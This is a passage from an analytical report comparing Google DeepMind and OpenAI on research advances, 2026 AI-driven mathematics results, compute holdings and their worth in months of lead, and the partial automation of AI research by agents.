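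This is the best quantitative evidence for Google's lead in ideas, but it has limitations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the result. The 3.7 figure is based on the assumption that labs had been following OpenAI's law exactly. About a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate remains unexplained, perhaps because of better training data. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models brought a gain equal to that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and OpenAI would deserve much of the credit for that gain.

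The dependence on scale also helps to explain why Google did not benefit more from the transformer. The transformer was a good improvement in a small experiment, but it became enormously valuable only with the huge training runs that OpenAI committed to first. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can overlook such ideas because they may look modest until somebody tests them at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if new algorithms mostly help at large scale, a sudden improvement in them brings limited benefits until a lab has the compute to use them.

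### The same problems for both labs

In July 2025 both labs attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each solved the first five within the students' time limit, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The official graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. OpenAI's procedure was weaker, but the company published its proofs, so any serious error would probably have come to light. The labs tied in 2025, but a year earlier DeepMind had come within one point of gold with more specialised systems, and OpenAI had announced nothing comparable.

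FirstProof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems from February 2026. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's mathematics agent solved six of them without human help, though experts disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI also reported six at first, but one of its proofs had a logical flaw, so its total fell to five, according to InfoQ (2026). People at OpenAI had also helped choose the best of several attempts.

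A difference of one problem in ten means little, especially when one answer is disputed. The labs' strengths overlapped only partly. Both solved problems 5, 9 and 10, but only DeepMind solved 2, 7 and 8, and only OpenAI solved 4 and 6. So in early 2026, Google was at least level with OpenAI in research mathematics.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

OpenAI pulled ahead over the following months. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Later, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced ten results on long-standing problems before the model's release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000.

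On September 8 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 copies of an internal model worked together and finished about 88 hours after the first ones started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI model up to then, "by a significant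 margin".

Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

One of the October results was a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The method engineers had used for decades takes about n log n steps for n data points. OpenAI's algorithm replaced log n with log n raised to a power just below 1. For a million points, ignoring constant factors, this saves far less than a billionth of the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expected no practical use soon, but argued that the ideas behind such results eventually lead to useful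 ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists another result from the release, a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps.

In late November OpenAI settled what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first concerns linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest delivery plan. OpenAI found an efficient algorithm for it whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of the many-sided shapes that such limits form. The mathematician Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear*, places both results among major AI-driven advances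 "in all areas of mathematics".

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. Neither OpenAI nor Google had proved it. The hypothesis specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a written paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers accepted it (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

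OpenAI had worked on the same problem. Its October release included a proof that the function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Anthropic had the complete answer six weeks later.

Anthropic and OpenAI also competed on two other problems. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Three days later, both companies proved that computing a quantity called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the similar-looking determinant. Mathematicians had considered this a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the 1970s. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic published first and its result is slightly stronger, because the minimum number of steps it proved grows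 slightly faster than OpenAI's.

Google followed on November 25 with six papers by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Cogentic worked without human mathematicians. One paper gives a method that uses random choices to break large numbers into their prime factors. It is the first improvement since 1992 in the guaranteed speed of such methods, but it is much too slow to threaten real encryption. Earlier in 2026, Google's system AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a typical cost of a few hundred dollars each, according to Aarhus University.

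A week later DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where factorisation is not unique. If numbers can include √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A structure called the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of this group, one for each odd prime. Mathematicians had proved the case of 3 in 1971 but could not even show that the average for 5 was finite, as 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains. DeepMind's system proved that the average for 5 is exactly 2, as predicted. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

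OpenAI was therefore ahead of Google in mathematics this autumn, having solved more problems and more famous ones. Google has published nothing on the three problems where OpenAI and Anthropic competed directly. But each lab chose its own problems, and OpenAI's success rate of about 9% cannot fairly be compared with AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, because the problems, dates and budgets differed. Google has also not said how many problems Cogentic tried besides those in its papers.

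News of a rival's success also seems to speed up a lab's work. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on a related equation, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two had solved that equation first.

### Biology and weather

DeepMind's clearest lead is in systems built for a single scientific field. AlphaFold 2 won an international contest in predicting protein structures by a wide margin in November 2020, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use them to plan experiments and look for drug targets. OpenAI has worked on protein design with a biotechnology company, but it has no specialized scientific system that researchers use as widely.

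DeepMind trained GraphCast on about four decades of weather records to predict the weather six hours ahead. The model forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. In 2023 DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A year later its successor, GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is, did even better against the conventional equivalent. The Chinese company Huawei had published a strong AI forecasting model a few months before GraphCast, but OpenAI has no comparable system.

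These successes are good evidence that DeepMind can choose an important scientific problem and solve it, but weaker evidence of who will build the best general model. OpenAI's mathematical results, by contrast, came from a general model of the kind it also sells.

### Why counting papers no longer works

Until a few years ago, counting papers and citations would have shown roughly which lab had the most ideas. OpenAI published its scaling law and the main details of GPT-3, and Google published the transformer and the corrected scaling law in full. In March 2023, however, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method. DeepMind has also become more secretive, delaying some papers by six months.

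Labs have the most reason to hide the ideas that would help competitors most. If a lab has ten new ideas and keeps the best two secret, it publishes only a fifth fewer papers but may withhold most of the value. Citation counts also understate the influence of secret work. Thousands of researchers cite the transformer paper because Google explained the design, whereas OpenAI never published a full account of how it trained o1, even though every frontier lab soon built a similar model. Citations also take years to build up, and they measure an idea's usefulness to everyone, including the lab's competitors.

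AI has now made paper counts even less useful for comparing labs. OpenAI's 722 papers in October were about 90 times as many as the eight that Google posted from Cogentic in November and December, a much larger gap than any plausible difference in inventiveness.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not explained its model's design, its training or how it found the proofs, so outsiders could not tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. He also objected that OpenAI gave no failure rate, though one can now be roughly estimated from the figure of about 4,000 attempted problems. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Google announced its six November papers without a blog post or press release, and posted the Cohen–Lenstra papers before the Lean code.

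Dated results on problems that both labs have tried are better evidence, and so are methods that rivals later adopt. Neither kind of evidence covers work that a lab keeps entirely to itself.

### What the record suggests about the next advance

Twelve advances are too few to establish that either lab is better at making them. Eight of the inventions in the table belong to just one of the two labs. If Google and OpenAI were equally inventive, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still happen by chance about 29% of the time. For first releases, where OpenAI leads Google seven to three, the equivalent figure is about 34%. The true probabilities are higher because the entries are not independent. GPT-3, for example, relied on the transformer and on OpenAI's scaling law. Only two of the twelve advances came after Google merged its labs in 2023, and each lab was first at scale with one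 of them.

The lab that made an advance often didn't get the main benefit, and since 2021 the other lab has usually caught up within eight months. If this continues, the lab that makes the next advance will have less than a year to turn it into better models, more customers or further research. Secrecy might extend that time, though it did little to protect OpenAI's lead in reasoning models.

Google has the better record in new network designs and specialised scientific systems, so it would be slightly more likely to make an advance of that kind. OpenAI has more often been first to show what a known method can do at much greater scale, and its mathematics work this autumn fits that pattern. But Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, so any estimate based on the older record should include a substantial chance that the next advance will come from another lab.

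## How much computing power each lab has, and how much an advantage is worth

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but Google DeepMind can use only some of them. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had about as much compute as OpenAI. Twice as much compute would put a lab only about five months ahead, judging by a good recent estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the need for compute. A lab that uses the extra compute for experiments may gain more.

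### What Google owns and what DeepMind can use

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The measure ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it more accurate for training models than for other uses.

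Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI owned almost none, because it rents its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's researchers therefore do not have as large a lead in computing power as the ownership figures suggest.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each lab can use, starting from what the companies have disclosed. The estimate for OpenAI is more certain because the company published the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this power into chips, using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time, and got 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from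 OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million.

DeepMind's figure takes more guesswork. Installing chips takes months, so Epoch AI assumed that about 69% of Google's chips were running, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Google's finance chief had said that around half of its machine learning compute served Google Cloud. Part of that half, which Epoch AI guessed was 35%, runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI also guessed that DeepMind had 57% of the other half, which DeepMind shares with products such as search, maps and advertising. The two shares add up to 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

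| Millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, end of 2025 | 5.0 (4.3–5.9), by all of Google | Almost none |
| Used by the lab, end of 2024 | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) |
| Used by the lab, end of 2025 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Research and training only, end of 2025 | About 1, on weak evidence | About 0.9 |

If the errors in the two estimates for 2025 are independent, there is roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind, which is close to a tie. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting them could raise the estimate by up to a quarter, but they matter little here because OpenAI may not be able to move them to research.

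### Training runs, experiments and customers

A lab divides its compute among experiments, the final training runs that produce the models it releases, and serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 the share for research and training was higher, and most of it went to experiments.

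OpenAI's final training run for GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 or more GPUs, which suggests how much of its computing power a lab devotes to such a run. If they were Nvidia GB200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the run occupied about a seventh of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by 2026.

Google doesn't publish how much of DeepMind's computing power goes to research. The best clue is a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development. Both figures include salaries and data as well as computing power. Because Google pays less for its chips, Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may well have had more computing power for research than OpenAI.

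SemiAnalysis estimated that an even higher share of Google's total compute, 40%, went to training at DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half of its compute served Cloud, because only a tenth would be left for the Gemini app, search, advertising and everything else.

Serving customers competes with research for the same chips. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year. A lab with a popular new product has to find more chips in a tight market, limit its customers' use, or take chips from its researchers. OpenAI can more easily justify taking chips from its researchers because it needs its customers' money to pay for its compute.

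### Google's TPUs and who gets them

SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs Google 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. Google also avoids the profit margin that a cloud company charges OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind pays under $1 per hour for computing power equivalent to one Nvidia H100, less than half what a lab that rents Nvidia chips pays.

TPUs may also be better for running very large models. Vladimir Nesov argued on an internet forum (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*) that labs would need TPUs or something similar to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters between 2026 and 2028, because there would not be enough suitable Nvidia systems. OpenAI keeps its models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has run into this limit.

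The supply of TPUs is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments and more than DeepMind was estimated to be using in total at the end of 2025.

DeepMind will not get all of these chips. Google Cloud was due to receive just over half of Google's machine learning compute in 2026, and Google has begun to sell TPUs outright. Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic to buy more than 20% of shipments through 2027. That share excludes hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents through Google Cloud, and many more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic said in April that a deal with Google and Broadcom would give it about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity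 from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. For comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis, which sells market research, also sells the quarter-by-quarter model behind the 20% figure, and the article advertises that model. The firm therefore benefits from striking findings, and only its paying clients can see how it reached this one. The general picture is more reliable than the exact percentage, because Anthropic itself has announced purchases on this scale.

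Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, defends selling chips to a competitor as a natural result of being a "platform company". He wants TPUs to become general-purpose infrastructure, with customers including the investment firm Citadel and the US Department of Energy. The financial case is strong. SemiAnalysis put Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the backlog of TPU orders at over $150 billion. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years from 2027. It gave a 59% chance that Anthropic's annualised spending there would exceed Gemini's revenue before 2028.

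If Google had refused to sell to Anthropic, Anthropic would not have been short of chips for long. It also rents from Amazon, and in May it agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX. Google would have lost income that helps pay for its own data centres.

The argument against selling is that Google is short of chips itself. It agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that these equal about 280,000 H100s, which puts the price at around $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than four times what DeepMind is thought to pay for its own. Kan and colleagues also point out that Google's sales are permanent, whereas Meta's and SpaceX's contracts let them take back the compute they rent out when their researchers need it.

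### What OpenAI has ordered

OpenAI has signed contracts for compute worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Oracle's share is about $300 billion and Microsoft's $250 billion. The total counts every contract at face value and includes upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. OpenAI has not set out the terms in a public filing, and outsiders don't know how easily it could cancel most of the contracts. Anthropic published its terms before going public, and about two-thirds of its $671.5 billion in contracts is non-cancelable.

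OpenAI's contracts cover several kinds of chip and many sites. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November it arranged to get 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years (Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). OpenAI has followed Google in designing its own chip, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September that Broadcom had started shipping it. If the chip works well, Google's cost advantage should shrink.

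Most of this capacity does not exist yet. One of the largest sites is in New Mexico, where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, about three times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle says it has secured all the money for its current round of building. That makes the data centres more likely to open on time.

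The figures for 2026 are partial. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to over 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal target for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts.

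There is no comparable forecast for DeepMind. Google started the year with computing power equivalent to 3.7 million H100s, and Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 3 million H100s in the second and third quarters combined. Even after subtracting the TPUs sold to Anthropic, Google's fleet is probably growing about as fast as OpenAI's, but how much of that growth has gone to DeepMind is unknown.

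### Converting compute into months

A lab can make up for having less compute by waiting until better algorithms make the same model cheaper to train. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves e-fold a year, and the leading lab has m times as much compute as its rival. After t months the rival needs e^(t/12) times less compute to reach a given level. It can match the leader's present model once that saving equals m, which gives:

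t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(e)

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that e is about 6. A twofold advantage would then be worth 12 × 0.69 / 1.79, or about 4.6 months, and a threefold advantage about 7.4 months.

Other values of e are plausible. The same researchers' earlier estimate, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, implies only about 2.5-fold a year. But progress may have sped up since Ho's later estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If algorithms everywhere improved at twice the old pace, e would be 6 × 6, or 36.

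*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a still higher figure. It looks at how quickly compute requirements fall for a level of capability that has already been reached, which is what matters to a lab trying to catch up. A critic in the discussion argued that the figure is probably too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | Twofold advantage | Threefold advantage |
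|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9.1 months | 14.4 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 36 | 2.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 3.2 months |

If e is 6, OpenAI's small compute advantage over DeepMind at the end of 2025 was worth less than three weeks. If one lab's compute was at the top of its interval and the other's was at the bottom, the lab with more compute had a lead of about five months, whichever lab that was. Even if Google had given DeepMind every AI chip it had running, leaving none for search, advertising or Cloud customers, DeepMind would have had about twice OpenAI's compute, an advantage worth four and a half months.

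The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far the TPU sales set DeepMind back. Suppose Google receives ten chips, sells two to Anthropic, and gives DeepMind its usual 46% of the other eight. If Google had instead divided all ten the same way, DeepMind would have had 25% more compute, worth about a month and a half. If both of the sold chips had gone to DeepMind, it would have had 54% more, worth nearly three months. Either difference matters when the leader can change within weeks, but the sales alone cannot take DeepMind out of contention.

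These results assume that both labs start with equally good algorithms, improve them at the same rate, and put the same share of their compute into the models being compared. Extra compute that the leader uses to serve customers doesn't give it a better model. The formula also assumes that the rival's compute stays constant. If it grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, the rival would match the leader's present model in 2.6 months instead of 4.6, though the leader would have a better model by then.

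The assumption that e is the same for every lab is probably wrong too, since some techniques, such as the transformer, help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one 4 times as efficient. With such a technique, an advantage in compute is worth more than the formula implies.

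### Whether compute decides the lead

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led OpenAI's work on scaling laws in 2020 but now puts more weight on algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

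*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. OpenAI therefore gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any improvement in pretraining, mostly through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so this is stronger evidence against simply racing to pretrain the biggest model than against the value of compute in general.

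The figure of 10^26 operations includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. These models compete most directly with the best from OpenAI and Google.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a model's final training run uses only a tiny part of a lab's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they would do 10^26 operations in about 30 hours, and about 300 times as many in a year. Training in more precise arithmetic would take perhaps twice as long. The rest of the year's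 compute goes to customers, other models and the experiments that let the final run use so little compute.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the number of operations needed to develop an idea from the number of chips needed. Researchers may have to train large models to test a new network design, which takes many operations. Testing a better way to divide work among chips may take few operations but still requires many chips at once.

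Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how researchers and experiments combine:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If two labs have equally productive researchers but one has twice the research compute, that lab improves its software about 37% faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). It makes as much progress in a year as the other makes in 16.4 months, so its lead grows by more than four months every year, as long as the other lab cannot copy its ideas. It also gets the one-off benefit of a larger training run. The exponents are one analyst's assumptions, and labs do copy each other, so the real gain is probably smaller. Still, by this reasoning, the compute DeepMind has for experiments matters more than the size of Gemini's largest run.

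The essay *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar distinction. Its guess is that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but it lists compute for experiments among the things algorithmic progress depends on. Any estimate that divides progress between algorithms and compute therefore counts some of compute's contribution under algorithms.

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that AI was probably held back by a lack of computing power rather than algorithms, since researchers had many of the field's basic ideas in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the machines to use them. This is good evidence about the field over decades, but weaker evidence about two labs in the same year, because a shortage that affects every lab slows them all without determining which is ahead.

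Recent results suggest that moderate differences in compute do not decide which lab leads. OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, worth two and a half months by the formula, but Anthropic has been at or near the top for much of 2026. Meta's AI lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic but has not led. Google DeepMind started the year with roughly as much as OpenAI but was well behind during the summer. Part of the reason may have been how Google divided its chips, which estimates of the lab's total compute don't show.

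## Whether AI that does research makes a lead grow

AI systems already do part of the research at both labs, but this does not necessarily make the leader harder to catch. If two labs automate their research equally well, the one behind stays the same number of months behind, although the gap between their models' abilities widens as progress speeds up. This delay can change if one lab has better inputs, if ideas pass between the labs, or if the leader hits an obstacle that lets the other catch up.

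### The research loop at Google

Research on a frontier model works as a loop. Researchers form a hypothesis about the training data, the network's design or a training algorithm. They run an experiment, evaluate the result and build the ideas that work into the next model. If that model is better at research, the next round can go faster. In the fully automated version, called recursive self-improvement, AI would do every step and start the next round itself.

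Google has not got that far, but Kavukcuoglu said in his November interviews that AI could already run some experiments and training on its own. According to DeepTech深科技, AI agents control part of the computing power Google uses for Gemini research, and Kavukcuoglu expects their share to rise. Outsiders do not know how large the share is.

AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in May 2025, is a small working example of the loop. Gemini writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and Gemini then modifies the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up one matrix operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by about 1%.

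The second saving is much smaller than the speed-up because the operation took only about a twentieth of training time. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1% saving is worth about two days of progress. Google can combine many such savings, and each is worth a lot of money on a large training run. But these results came from much older models, so they are a poor guide to what Google's agents can do with Gemini 4.

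### What OpenAI has handed to AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, is much more detailed. It uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write code. By August they were using agents more for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

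OpenAI measured this by counting tokens, which understates planning, because deciding what to research takes far fewer words than writing a program. But it also said that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total had been smaller than the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but it measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

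OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had much more compute by then. After attendance fell, one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026. It defined an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled human several days. OpenAI chose this definition and measured the results itself, and the definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI probably did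 meet its goal as defined, but its researchers could not yet rely on agents to finish a day's work alone.

A second internal study, from November, covers shorter tasks. DeepTech深科技 reports that the agents' estimated rate of completing two-to-four-hour tasks without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

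The 46% figure in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) covers tasks that researchers had delegated. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so agents could probably do a smaller share of the researchers' work as a whole. But if researchers delegated harder tasks as their trust grew, the agents improved more than the doubling suggests.

### How much partial automation speeds up research

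If a share f of the work runs k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If agents do half of the work ten times faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other half.

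| Share automated (f) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

A lab that has automated half of its research therefore gains little from faster agents and a lot from agents that can do more kinds of work. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

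The formula also gives a rough estimate of what the November study means for project speed. Suppose a project consists entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents instantly complete the ones they can while people do the rest as before. A success rate of 23% would make the project 1.3 times as fast, and 46% would make it about 1.9 times as fast. People would spend some of the saved time checking the agents' work, though they could recover some by letting agents retry. Real projects also involve waiting for experiments to finish, and better agents do little to shorten that wait.

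Tadepalli's formula for combining labour and research compute gives a similar range. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean 4.1 times as much labour, and research would go 2.2 times as fast. If an agent's hour were worth only a quarter as much, research would go 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI has not published a figure for its overall speed-up, but it warned that progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

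### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, its own record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which contained the record, argued that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

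The record uses log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. To calculate it, a lab runs the model on text it has not seen and averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

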